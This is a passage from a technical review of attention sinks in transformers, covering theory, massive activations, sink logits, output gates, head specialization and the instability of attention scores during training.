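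Each input in this task has a start token, ordinary tokens with random content, and one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the attention layer must output the average of all tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must output zero. The apostrophe head similarly does something specific in one situation and nothing otherwise. Ran-Milo scores a model by its largest error on any possible input.

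His main theorem concerns a single softmax layer with one head. If the largest error is small enough, the layer must give the start token at least 1 − ε of its weight at every position except the trigger, for any ε chosen in advance. (A small fraction of inputs, also chosen in advance, may be exceptions.)

The idea behind the proof is that the ordinary tokens need informative value vectors, or the layer could not average them at the trigger. Attending to them anywhere else would then produce an output that should not be there. The proof assumes that a layer with a tiny error gives some of its weight to other tokens, and derives a contradiction:

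1. At the first position, the start token can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1. The output has to be almost zero, so the start token's value vector is almost zero.
2. If the layer often gives substantial weight to tokens other than the start token, then in a fixed share of inputs some ordinary token x gets at least a certain weight γ.
3. Adding tokens to a softmax can only lower the weights of the tokens already there. The weight of x is therefore at least as large in a sequence of just two or three tokens. The output has to be almost zero there too, which forces the weight of x times its value vector to be almost zero, and the same then holds in the long sequence. Since the weight is at least γ, the value vector of x must itself be almost zero.
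4. The content of tokens varies continuously, so there must be two such tokens, z and z′, that differ by a fixed amount in a single component.
5. Consider the sequences "start, z, trigger" and "start, z′, trigger". If t is the trigger token, the correct outputs are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2. But the start token, z and z′ all contribute almost nothing, so both actual outputs are nearly multiples of the trigger's value vector. One can choose z and z′ so that their difference points in another direction, and then the layer cannot be right about both.

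These steps cover the positions before the trigger. For later positions, Ran-Milo first shows that the trigger gets almost no weight, then moves the trigger to the end of the sequence, which reduces the problem to the case above.

The theorem for several layers is much weaker. It guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions. It also assumes a stack of attention layers without MLPs or residual connections, so it does not apply directly to an ordinary transformer.

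ReLU attention can solve this task with zero error and no sink. In the construction, the score is 1 when the current token is the trigger and the other token is not the start token, and 0 otherwise. When the trigger is at position j, the j − 1 relevant tokens each have a score of 1, and dividing by j − 1 gives exactly their average. At other positions, all weights are zero, so the output is zero too.

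A footnote extends the main theorem to any rule that meets two conditions. The total weight must never fall below some positive constant, and adding a token must never raise the weight of another. Sigmoid attention with division meets both, which fits the 30 percent sink rate that Gu and colleagues measured. Sparsemax also meets both, so assigning some tokens exactly zero weight does not remove the need for a sink on this task. Plain sigmoid and ReLU attention fail the first condition because their total weight can be arbitrarily small or zero. Nakanishi's length-scaled softmax has weights that sum to one, but it fails the second condition because a longer text sharpens all the weights and can raise the highest one.

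In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, single-layer softmax models gave the start token nearly all their weight at every position except the trigger, and ReLU models gave it almost none. Ran-Milo also trained deeper models with several heads and residual connections, which the theorem does not cover. All four heads of a two-layer softmax model had sinks. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads each, every layer had at least one head with a sink, but one head in the last layer gave the start token almost no weight. No head in the corresponding ReLU models had a sink.

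### Massive activations

Tokens that serve as sinks usually also have values several orders of magnitude larger than normal in a few channels of the residual stream. Researchers call these values massive activations, and have often treated them and sinks as parts of one phenomenon because they tend to occur on the same tokens.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the extreme values in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early MLP blocks, which add them to the residual stream. The values persist through most of the network because later blocks only add to the stream, and add far smaller amounts to these channels. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel the values by adding others of similar size and opposite sign.

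The MLPs in these models multiply two linear transformations of their input, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. For the tokens in question, that function changes almost nothing. Each output channel is then a quadratic function of the normalized input vector h, and in the affected channels a single direction s dominates:

output in channel k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

In these channels, λₖ is very large and s is nearly the same. A token whose vector points along s therefore gets extreme values in all of them, always in roughly the same proportions. Most token vectors have only a small component along s.

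The first token reliably produces massive activations because it attends only to itself. Attention then reduces to a fixed linear transformation, which steers any token in that position toward s. In each of seven models, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Periods and line breaks can also produce them in later positions, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

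Massive activations help to form sinks because of how these models use layer normalization. In the common pre-norm design, each block receives a copy of the residual stream rescaled to a fixed length. Suppose a vector with 4,096 channels has the values 1,000 and −500 in two channels and values of about 1 in the rest. Rescaling it to length 64 turns the two large values into about 57 and −29 and the others into about 0.06. A token with 2,000 and −1,000 in the same two channels ends up with almost the same vector.

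Layer normalization thus removes most of the differences between these tokens, so their keys are nearly constant across texts. A head can then learn queries that match this key better than they match ordinary keys, which gives it a sink in any context.

A constant key is useful for a sink, but models can also form sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. They measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better.

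| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function applied to each channel in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Training loss only from position 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

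Extra normalization limits what each block can add to the residual stream, so extreme values cannot build up. The bounded function works on each channel separately, so a large value in one channel doesn't shrink the others, and massive activations are no longer useful. Both changes left the sinks in place. Changing which positions counted toward the training loss removed most sinks but made the largest activations about ten times as large. None of these changes made perplexity worse.

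Models with a simpler MLP, or with attention layers only, also developed sinks and unusually large activations, so the MLP's multiplication is not essential either. Without an efficient amplifier, however, the activations reached only about 640 to 690.

### Necessary for a task, but not for every head

Ran-Milo proves that softmax models need sinks for a particular task, in which a layer must output almost exactly zero at most positions and use the content of the same tokens at others. Sun and colleagues removed most sinks from softmax models without increasing perplexity. Both results can hold because predicting text well may not require many heads that do Ran-Milo's task.

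The two papers also count different things. The theorem for several layers requires only one sink, in one layer and at one position. Sun and colleagues count the heads whose average weight on the first token is high. Even the lowest share they report, 1.2 percent, would be about 12 heads in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Their count may miss a head that attends to the first token only some of the time.

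Unlike the theorem's single layer, a full transformer can also use other heads or the MLP to cancel an unwanted output, and a small error may not matter. Sun and colleagues also tested a learned gate on each head's output, which reduced the share of heads with sinks to 6 percent. The gate can make the output zero whatever the attention weights are, so the proof no longer applies.

The theorem does not mention massive activations, so the two accounts do not conflict on them. They differ only in emphasis. Ran-Milo calls normalization the fundamental driver of sinks, while Sun and colleagues stress the size of the heads and the range of context lengths in training. Both can be right, because the sum-to-one constraint makes a sink the simplest way for a head to abstain, and training determines how often abstaining is worthwhile. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid comparison supports the first claim,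 and the training-position experiments support the second. It remains unclear whether the heads that lost their sinks in those experiments abstained in another way or stayed active. Measuring the size of their outputs would help settle this.

### Do sinks prevent overmixing?

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also benefit the network as a whole. Attention mixes information between tokens, and if many layers do this, the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. They call this overmixing. A head that attends to a sink mixes very little, so sinks could keep the vectors distinct.

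To make this precise, they ask how much a small change to token i at the input can alter token j after L layers. They derive an upper bound of the form

Cᴸ × Σ (product of the attention weights along a path from i to j)

where C limits how much any layer can amplify a change, and the sum runs over all paths through the layers. The weights are totals over all heads, with an extra term for the residual connection. Weight on the first token is not available for paths between other tokens, so sinks lower the bound. More layers and longer texts add paths, which leads to the prediction that large models and models trained on long texts have more sinks.

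Some of the evidence supports this. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink rises from 46 percent at 8 billion parameters to 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion. Among models with 120 million parameters trained on the same total amount of text, sinks were almost absent in those trained on sequences of 128 tokens and common in those trained on much longer ones.

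Other results fit the overmixing explanation less well. Gu and colleagues compared several model families and found that sinks became clearly more common with model size in only one, Pythia. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, raising the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the share of heads with sinks only from 42 to 46 percent. Leaving early positions out of the training loss removed most sinks, even though a model that has to predict only in long contexts should need the most protection from overmixing. Sun and colleagues conclude instead that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words.

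Barbero and colleagues also tested the idea directly in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and following the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the start token. This suggests that sinks limit mixing, but removing the start token may also disrupt the model in other ways. In small models they had trained with a start token always present, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Sinks do reduce mixing, since a dormant head moves little information, but the evidence that models form them for this reason is weaker than the evidence that heads use them to abstain.

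### Reading attention maps that contain sinks

In a plot of attention weights, a sink appears as a bright column that makes the other weights look faint. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.95 and a relevant token 0.04. The relevant token is hard to see in the plot, but it may supply most of the head's output because the first token's value vector is so short.

Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to one makes the pattern visible but hides how much the head contributes. The relevant token's weight becomes 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. A head that gives the first token 0.9995 and another token 0.0004 would also show a weight of 0.8 after rescaling, even though it contributes a hundred times less.

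If the sink's value vector is short, a weight near one on the sink means that the head is switched off at that position. Guo and colleagues' ablations support this interpretation in their small model. Barbero and colleagues suggest using the share of heads with sinks as a rough measure of how active a layer is. By this measure, the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models are the most active.

Researchers first have to check the length of the value vector, because some heads that concentrate on a single token use it to send information everywhere, as Fesser and colleagues found in an image model. They also have to test more than one kind of text. The Llama 2 head that is dormant on Wikipedia would look dispensable in a study that used only prose, and removing the head and testing the model on prose would seem to confirm this.

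## Letting a softmax head output nothing: sink logits and gates

An attention sink lets a softmax head output almost nothing, but the model has to reserve a real token as the sink and learn a value vector with a small norm for it. Designers can instead build this ability into the layer by adding a term to the softmax denominator or by multiplying the head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1.

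### A term in the denominator

The simplest version comes from a blog post. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed adding one to the denominator:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

When all three scores are −4, each exponential is about 0.018, so each weight falls from 0.33 under softmax to about 0.017. The weights add up to only 0.05, so the head outputs almost nothing. When the scores are 2, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.76, 0.10 and 0.04, close to softmax's 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The rule keeps the same ratio between any two weights as softmax, because only the total changes. It is equivalent to adding an invisible token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero.

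Miller wanted to make models easier to compress, and he blamed softmax for the extreme activations that make it hard to store a model's numbers at low precision. He was "99.44% sure" that adding one to softmax's denominator would solve the problem, but he ran no experiments.

The constant has less effect on long texts. A thousand tokens with a score of −4 contribute 18.3 to the denominator, so together they get 95 percent of the weight. A sink logit replaces the constant with a number b that each head learns:

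wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

With b = 0, this is Miller's rule, and as b falls toward minus infinity, it approaches softmax. Raising b to 5.9 reduces the total weight on those thousand tokens to 5 percent. But b stays fixed after training, so with 100,000 such tokens, the same head would give them 83 percent of its weight.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models in which every head has a sink logit. The larger model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so sink logits make up only 2,304 of its 117 billion parameters. Every second layer limits attention to a window of 128 tokens, which limits how many irrelevant tokens the sink logit has to outweigh. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also has sink logits.

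In gpt-oss, the sink logits take a large share of the weight. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, ran eight passages of Wikipedia text through the smaller model. In the layers with a limited window, the sink logits took 48 percent of the weight on average and the first token only 0.3 percent. In the layers with full attention, the sink logits took 34 percent. In six of these twelve layers, the first token still received 9 to 17 percent of the weight, but its value vector was at least as long as a typical one, so it adds something to the output, unlike an ordinary sink.

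### A gate on the output

An output gate leaves the attention weights alone and scales the result:

o′ᵢ = σ(xᵢW) ⊙ oᵢ

Here oᵢ is the head's usual output, xᵢ is the current token's residual-stream vector after layer normalization, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ is channel-by-channel multiplication. The gate can be one number for the whole head or one per channel. If three tokens each have a score of −4, softmax still gives each a weight of one third, but a gate value of 0.05 shrinks the head's output to a twentieth of its length.

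A sink logit also works as a gate. If L is the logarithm of Σₖ exp(sₖ), then a head with a sink logit outputs

σ(L − b) × (the ordinary softmax output)

For three scores of −4, L is −2.9, so with b = 0 the factor is 0.05. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity and extends it to ordinary softmax models. If the sink token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately the softmax average over the other tokens, multiplied by one minus the sink's weight.

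A sink logit shrinks a head's output only when the head's scores are low. An output gate depends on the current token's vector, so it can shrink the output even when an earlier token has a high score.

### Which gates remove the sink

Output gates became popular after a large comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team, which now uses them in its hybrid models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 variants on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. They used 1.7-billion-parameter dense models and 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. The table compares mixture-of-experts models trained on 400 billion tokens. Its activation column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

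| Gate | Weight on first token | Largest activation | Average gate value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | – | 6.026 |
| On the output, one number per channel | 4.8% | 94 | 0.12 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 0.17 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 0.27 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 0.22 | 5.820 |
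| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 0.34 | 5.917 |
| On the output, limited to values from 0.5 to 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 0.65 | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current token, and its value can fall close to zero. A gate needs all three properties to let a head output almost nothing for one token and contribute for the next. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter models. Gates that depended on the current token removed sinks if each head or channel had its own gate. A single gate shared by all heads left more sinks, and fixed gates did not help.

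A gate on the value vectors fails because it gives each earlier token a single multiplier that applies to every later query. If a head needs a token's value for one query but has to abstain for the next, the gate cannot change between them, so the head still has to move its attention weight somewhere harmless.

Wang observed this directly in models with 124 million parameters. The baseline gave the first token 6.0 percent of its attention weight, averaged over all heads, and that token's value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. With a gate computed from each value vector, the first token still got 7.1 percent. Its value vector was not short, but the gate shrank it before it reached the output. With a sink logit, which competes with each query's scores, the first token got 0.5 percent and had a value vector of normal length.

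The value gate in Qiu and colleagues' comparison reduced the largest activations to about an eighth of the baseline's, while nearly a third of the attention weight stayed on the first token. This is further evidence that sinks don't need massive activations. These experiments show which gates remove sinks but not exactly how, and *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) still calls the mechanism behind output gating unclear.

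### Better models, but not only because of abstention

Extra parameters alone do not explain the improvement in perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. The gate with one value per channel adds 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The gate with one value per head adds just 1.6 million parameters and achieves 88 percent of the improvement.

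Abstention does not explain all of the improvement either. The gate that can't go below 0.5 gives nearly half of it, although that gate can't reduce a head's output to zero. Qiu and colleagues also tried rescaling each head's output to a standard length, without a gate. This makes it harder for a head to produce a small output, yet it lowered perplexity to 5.847, about two thirds of the full improvement. They attribute much of the benefit to non-linearity. The value and output matrices are two consecutive linear maps, so together they are equivalent to a single linear map of limited rank. A gate or a normalization step between them lets the layer compute functions that a single linear map can't.

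Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer dense model trained on a trillion tokens, the baseline diverged at a peak learning rate of 0.008, while the gated model trained normally and reached a perplexity of 7.08. At a lower rate of 0.0053, both models trained, and the baseline reached 7.36 and the gated model 7.10. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. In the longest run, on 3.5 trillion tokens, gating lowered perplexity by less, from 6.18 to 6.13.

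The gated model's advantage grew when Qiu and colleagues extended both models to longer texts. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the two models scored about the same at that length on RULER, a long-context benchmark. The researchers then extended both to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which changes the position signals. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the baseline 31.7. The researchers suspect that the baseline relied on its sinks to control its attention weights and that the changed position signals disrupted the sinks, but they did not test this.

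### Abstention and noise filtering

Wang tried to measure how much of a gate's benefit comes from abstention and how much from what he calls noise filtering. A value vector can contain traces of features that are irrelevant to the head, because models store more features than they have dimensions. Softmax attention averages this interference in with the relevant features, but a gate that depends on the content of each value vector could suppress it.

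A value gate can do both jobs. If wⱼ are the attention weights and gⱼ the gate values, let Z = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ. Then

Σⱼ wⱼgⱼvⱼ = Z × Σⱼ (wⱼgⱼ / Z) vⱼ

Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5, and their gates are 1 and 0.2. The gated output is the same as using weights of 0.83 and 0.17 and then multiplying the result by Z = 0.6. The gate thus moves weight between tokens and also lowers the total. When Wang trained a gate that could only move weight, it stayed almost fully open and changed the loss by less than 0.002 at each of three model sizes. The benefit of the full gate therefore seems to depend on lowering the total, which is impossible when the weights must sum to one.

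To separate the two effects, he used a sink logit to let heads abstain, then measured what a value gate adds. He trained GPT-2-style models of four sizes, with three random seeds each, and compared models that shared a seed. The table shows how much each change reduced the loss, with standard errors. The projection gate depends on a learned direction in the value vector, and the norm gate depends only on the vector's length.

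| Change | 10M parameters | 50M | 124M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink logit added to the baseline | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 |
| Projection gate added to the sink logit | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |
| Norm gate added to the sink logit | −0.0008 ± 0.0013 | 0.0030 ± 0.0009 | 0.0036 ± 0.0006 | 0.0084 ± 0.0039 |

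In the smallest models, abstention accounts for most of the benefit. By 50 million parameters, the projection gate adds about as much as the sink logit. There is only weak evidence for Wang's conclusion that filtering accounts for an equal share at 350 million parameters, because one run supplies most of the sink logit's average gain. The sink logit reduced the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 in the three seeds. The evidence that the gates add something is clearer, since both combined models beat the sink logit alone in every seed at this size.

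The sink logits absorbed more weight in larger models, from 12 percent at 10 million parameters to 54 percent at 350 million, but the reduction in loss did not grow. Wang attributes this to larger softmax models getting better at approximating a zero output with an ordinary sink. Consistent with this, the first token had more weight and a shorter value vector in the 350-million-parameter baseline than in the 124-million-parameter one.

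A value vector of exactly zero also seems to matter. In the smallest models, Wang tried a learned extra token with an unconstrained value vector, which reduced the loss by 0.0025 ± 0.0041, indistinguishable from no effect. Miller's constant reduced it by 0.0160 ± 0.0027.

Wang also added interference to trained models. He took the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors and added to each a vector from an unrelated text, scaled to 0.4 times the median length. In the 124-million-parameter models, the loss rose by 0.110 in the baseline, 0.021 with a sink logit and 0.042 with a norm gate. The sink logit helped because the model gave the corrupted tokens less weight, 20 percent instead of 36. The model with the norm gate gave them 44 percent, so its protection must come from filtering. With interference twice as strong, many corrupted vectors became long enough to pass the norm gate, and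 that model did worse than the baseline.

These tests used one seed per model, but the differences are large enough to matter for interpretability. The same change to a value vector can do five times as much damage in one architecture as in another, so researchers who compare causal interventions across architectures can't treat effect size as a direct measure of a token's importance.

### Attention heads as a mixture of experts

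Fu and colleagues use the gate identity to describe an attention layer as a mixture of experts. The heads are the experts, and the gates, whether explicit or formed by a sink, set how much each head contributes. In this view, an ordinary softmax model learns a router when it forms a sink.

The analogy is limited because an attention layer computes every head and scales the results afterward, whereas a mixture-of-experts layer usually saves computation by running only the experts its router selects. Experts also compete for selection, while each head's gate does not depend on the others.

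Mixture-of-experts models often come to rely on a few experts, and Fu and colleagues looked for the same problem in attention. They averaged each head's gate value over many tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next, which use ordinary softmax, sink logits and output gates respectively. In all three, some heads had consistently high values and many others had very low ones. In smaller models they trained themselves, this imbalance grew during training under all three designs, fastest with explicit gates.

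Fu and colleagues then added a penalty for unequal use of heads. Average benchmark scores rose by 0.15 to 1.40 points across three model sizes and three designs. With the penalty, the active heads varied between datasets instead of being the same on every one. This could help researchers learn what each head does, but it could also spread a mechanism over more heads. They did not look for circuits in these models.

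A head's average gate value is also a poor guide to its importance. The Llama 2 head that is active on code but not on prose would have a low average on a sample that is mostly prose. Gate values aren't directly comparable between heads either, because larger weights in the output matrix can compensate for a smaller gate.

### Do heads specialize more when they can abstain?

The most direct evidence on readability comes from a synthetic task. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) extends single-location regression to several heads. The relevant token carries a signal that combines several hidden features and changes from sequence to sequence. The layer has to pick out that token from the noise and output it. Each head learns one direction and scores tokens by their component along it, and the layer averages the heads' outputs.

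Suppose the signal points along a direction k in half the sequences and along −k in the other half. A head aligned with k attends to the right token in the first half. In the second half, the right token tends to get the lowest score, so the head spreads its weight over noise. A second head aligned with −k has the opposite problem. In every sequence, one of the two heads adds noise, and softmax cannot turn that head off.

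Sagitova and colleagues prove that softmax's error on such data cannot fall below a fixed positive value. Giving each head a learned output scale doesn't help, because the scale can't change from one sequence to the next. With a sink logit, the misaligned head's scores are too low relative to the sink, so the head outputs almost nothing. The error then approaches zero as the signal gets stronger, if the layer also learns an overall scale to compensate for the heads that output almost nothing.

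They also propose a rule called Bayes-softmax, in which all H heads share a denominator. The weight of token j in head h is

wₕⱼ = exp(sₕⱼ + bₕ) / ((1/H) Σ exp(sₘₖ + bₘ))

where the sum runs over every head m and every token k, and each head learns its own bias b. A head with high scores takes weight away from the others, so a misaligned head loses its influence when another head has found the token. If the signal can take only a limited number of forms, Bayes-softmax with one head for each form can reach the lowest possible error.

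The trained layers differed in how readable they were:

- Attention maps: with softmax, heads that missed the relevant token put their weight on noise. Sink logits made these maps cleaner, and Bayes-softmax more so.
- Removing heads: with eight heads and four features, about four heads were dispensable under all three rules. Removing more did greater damage under the two rules that allow abstention, which suggests that each remaining head had a more distinct job.
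- Features: softmax heads learned mixtures. With two features, for example, four heads learned the four combinations of plus or minus the first and plus or minus the second. Heads with sink logits also learned mixtures. Only with Bayes-softmax did they tend to align with single features.

The third difference was clear when the signal was a handwritten digit. Each of ten softmax heads learned a blur of several digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads learned recognizably different digits. Letting heads abstain was therefore enough to produce cleaner maps, but learning separate features also required competition between heads. About the same number of heads was necessary under each rule, so the circuits did not get smaller.

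The task probably exaggerates softmax's disadvantage. It has no start token with a short value vector, so a softmax head cannot abstain the way heads in language models do, by attending to a sink. The model also has only one layer and no residual stream or output matrix, so no later component can remove the noise. Sagitova and colleagues point out that in another simplified task, redundant heads become harmless. Their results show that a normalization rule can change what heads specialize in, but they don't show that sink logits do this in a language model.

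### Reading a model with gates

Sink logits make attention maps easier to read because most of the bright first column disappears and the total weight at each position shows how active the head is. Wang notes that a widely used implementation of gpt-oss drops the sink logit's share before it returns the weights, so that share is one minus the sum of the returned weights. Rescaling them to sum to one would remove this information.

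Output gates also remove the sink from the attention map, but the map then no longer shows whether the head wrote anything. In an ordinary softmax head, a sink with a short value vector indicates that the head is inactive, but an inactive head in a gated model can have any pattern. For example, it may give 0.9 of its weight to a plausible-looking token and still write almost nothing because its gate is at 0.01. A nearly closed gate also shrinks the gradient that reaches the scores, so training does little to shape the pattern at such positions, and the pattern may have no function.

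Gate values are often low, averaging between 0.12 and 0.17 in Qiu and colleagues' two best models. So a gated model's attention weights are as visible as before, but they are probably less faithful on their own. A fair plot would multiply each weight by the gate and by the length of the value vector. Researchers could also intervene on the gate and the attention pattern separately to test whether a head's effect depends on when it is active or on which tokens it attends to.

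A bright column in a gated model's attention map may also have a different meaning. Fesser and colleagues trained large image models with and without output gates. Gating reduced the number of suppressing sinks, which suppress a head's output, from 0.25 per image to zero. It raised the number of broadcasting sinks, which send shared information to the whole image, from 0.09 to 3.80. In existing image models, they showed that setting a suppressing sink's value vector to zero changes little, while zeroing a broadcasting sink's value vector alters later representations considerably. Image models let every position attend to every other, so language models may behave differently. The attention that gpt-oss still gives the first token resembles a broadcasting sink, since that token's value vector has normal length, but Wang did not test it with an intervention.

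Some weight may also remain on ordinary sinks. Fu and colleagues report that the first token still receives substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has sink logits. They add that models with output gates may form further sinks, which would act as a second, hidden gate. A reader would then have to check both gates to know whether a head is active.

Using one gate value per head rather than one per channel also makes circuits easier to trace. In an ordinary head, the value and output matrices combine into one fixed matrix that describes what the head writes when it attends to a given token. A single gate value per head changes the length of that contribution but not its direction, so the fixed matrix still gives the direction. With a separate gate value for each channel, the direction also depends on the current token, and no single matrix describes what the head copies. Perplexity was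 only slightly worse with the per-head gate, at 5.792 compared with 5.761 for the per-channel gate.

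## Growing attention scores and unstable training

An attention head may still become too selective even if its output can be close to zero. In some training runs, attention scores grow into the thousands, softmax puts nearly all its weight on single tokens, and the loss jumps or diverges. Output gates make training more stable, but many large models also limit the scores directly. The most common method, QK-norm, changes what researchers can learn from a head's weight matrices.

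### From long queries to a diverging loss

A score depends on the lengths of the query and the key and on the angle θ between them:

s = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ / √d

The cosine cannot exceed one, so scores can keep growing only if queries or keys get longer. Because layer normalization fixes the size of the inputs, this growth must come from the query and key matrices. Doubling both matrices quadruples every score.

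Large scores affect learning through the derivative of softmax:

∂wᵢ/∂sⱼ = wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) if i = j, and −wᵢwⱼ otherwise

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens with scores of 1 and 0. The first token gets a weight of 0.73, and the derivative of that weight with respect to its score is 0.20. If the queries and keys become three times as long, the scores become 9 and 0, the weight rises to 0.9999 and the derivative falls to 0.0001. The gradient through the weights is then about 1,600 times smaller, so training can hardly correct a head that has picked the wrong token.

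When two scores are equal, the derivative of each weight with respect to its own score is 0.25 however large the scores are, so the gradient does not vanish there. If both scores are 1,000, raising one by 1 percent moves its weight from 0.5 to 0.99995. If both are 1, the same percentage change moves it only to 0.5025. With large scores, a small update can therefore switch a head's whole output from one token to another. The gradient for the query matrix is proportional to the length of the keys, so long keys make it spike at these near-ties. The resulting updates can make the loss jump and lengthen the queries and keys further.

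*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on its trillion-parameter open-weight model, describes a test run of a 53-billion-parameter model in which the largest attention score quickly passed 1,000. According to the report, scores that large usually lead to loss spikes and occasional divergence. The test used Muon, an optimizer that learns more from each token than the standard Adam but seems more prone to this problem. Muon's updates are equally strong in all their directions, while Adam's are concentrated in a few. The report conjectures that Muon's updates therefore line up more often with directions in which the weights are already large. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so growth in both matrices compounds.

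### Entropy collapse

An influential early paper, *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko et al., 2023), tracked the entropy of attention, −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ, which is log n when n tokens share the weight equally and zero when one token has all of it. In image, translation and speech models, entropy dropped sharply as training became unstable. Doubling the learning rate of a well-tuned image model made entropy fall to nearly zero and training diverge.

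They also proved a lower bound on entropy. Let σ be the largest singular value of the combined query-key matrix, multiplied by a measure of the size of the inputs. For 1,000 tokens, the bound is 6.4 at σ = 5, close to the maximum possible entropy of 6.9, but falls to 0.48 at σ = 10 and 0.005 at σ = 15. A moderate increase in the weights is therefore enough to make collapse possible, although the bound does not imply that it will happen.

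To test whether sharp attention causes instability, Zhai and colleagues multiplied all attention scores by ten during training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy fell to nearly zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, but with lower accuracy. A sudden rise in scores can therefore cause instability, depending on when it happens. Gradients tended to be too large rather than too small, which fits the near-ties described above.

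One remedy divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by a learned number. On an image task, this made all eight training configurations converge, even without layer normalization, when seven of them had previously diverged.

Later evidence supports the role of the query and key matrices but makes low entropy seem less likely to be the underlying problem. Xie, Xie and colleagues (*One QK Channel, Many Sources*, 2026) reproduced a collapse in GPT-2-sized models and traced it to running totals that the attention code stored in a 16-bit format. All six runs with these totals collapsed within 1,400 steps. The researchers then left the fault in place and corrected the gradients of one part of the model at a time. Correcting only the query and key gradients kept all eight runs stable across four architectures, whereas seven of eight runs collapsed when they corrected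 only the MLP gradients.

The failure can also start outside the attention computation. When Xie and colleagues instead rounded the gradients of the MLPs and value matrices to four bits, all four runs collapsed after the same growth in the query matrix. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update along the three strongest directions of the query and key matrices. The query matrix's largest singular value stayed between 11 and 15, and no run collapsed. When they removed an equal amount from other directions, that value reached 237 to 491, and two of four runs collapsed. This is strong evidence that growth in a few directions drives the failure, at least in small models trained at low precision.

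Low entropy is normal in healthy models, where many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink. Such heads can also have the largest scores without causing trouble, as *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found in a model whose largest score changed by at most 1 percent during fine-tuning. Runaway growth in scores during training seems to be a better warning sign than a high score or low entropy.

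### Normalizing, capping and clipping

QK-norm rescales every query and key to a standard size before the head computes scores:

q̂ = g ⊙ q / r(q)

Here r(q) is the root mean square of the query's entries, and g contains one learned gain per channel, shared by all tokens. Keys are normalized the same way, with their own gains. If all gains are 1, each query and key has length √d, so every score lies between −√d and √d, or −8 and 8 for a head of dimension 64. Training can widen this range by raising the gains.

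QK-norm has little effect on the loss when training is already stable. In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with and without it. QK-norm lowered validation loss by 0.09 at 190 million parameters and by 0.02 at 370 million. It made no difference at 760 million and 1 billion, and at 7 billion the model without it had a validation loss 0.01 lower.

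Attention scores can still grow under QK-norm. Some models, including OLMo 3, normalize the queries of all heads in a layer together. One head can then account for most of the combined length, so with 32 heads its scores can be up to 32 times as large as under separate normalization. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reported persistent growth in a few heads under this design with Muon, and normalizing each head separately suppressed it. Scores can also grow because the gains grow. *DriveZero* (2026) reported a largest score of 5,125 in a driving model despite QK-norm, which is possible only if the gains have grown far above 1.

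A second remedy caps the scores with the hyperbolic tangent:

s′ = c · tanh(s / c)

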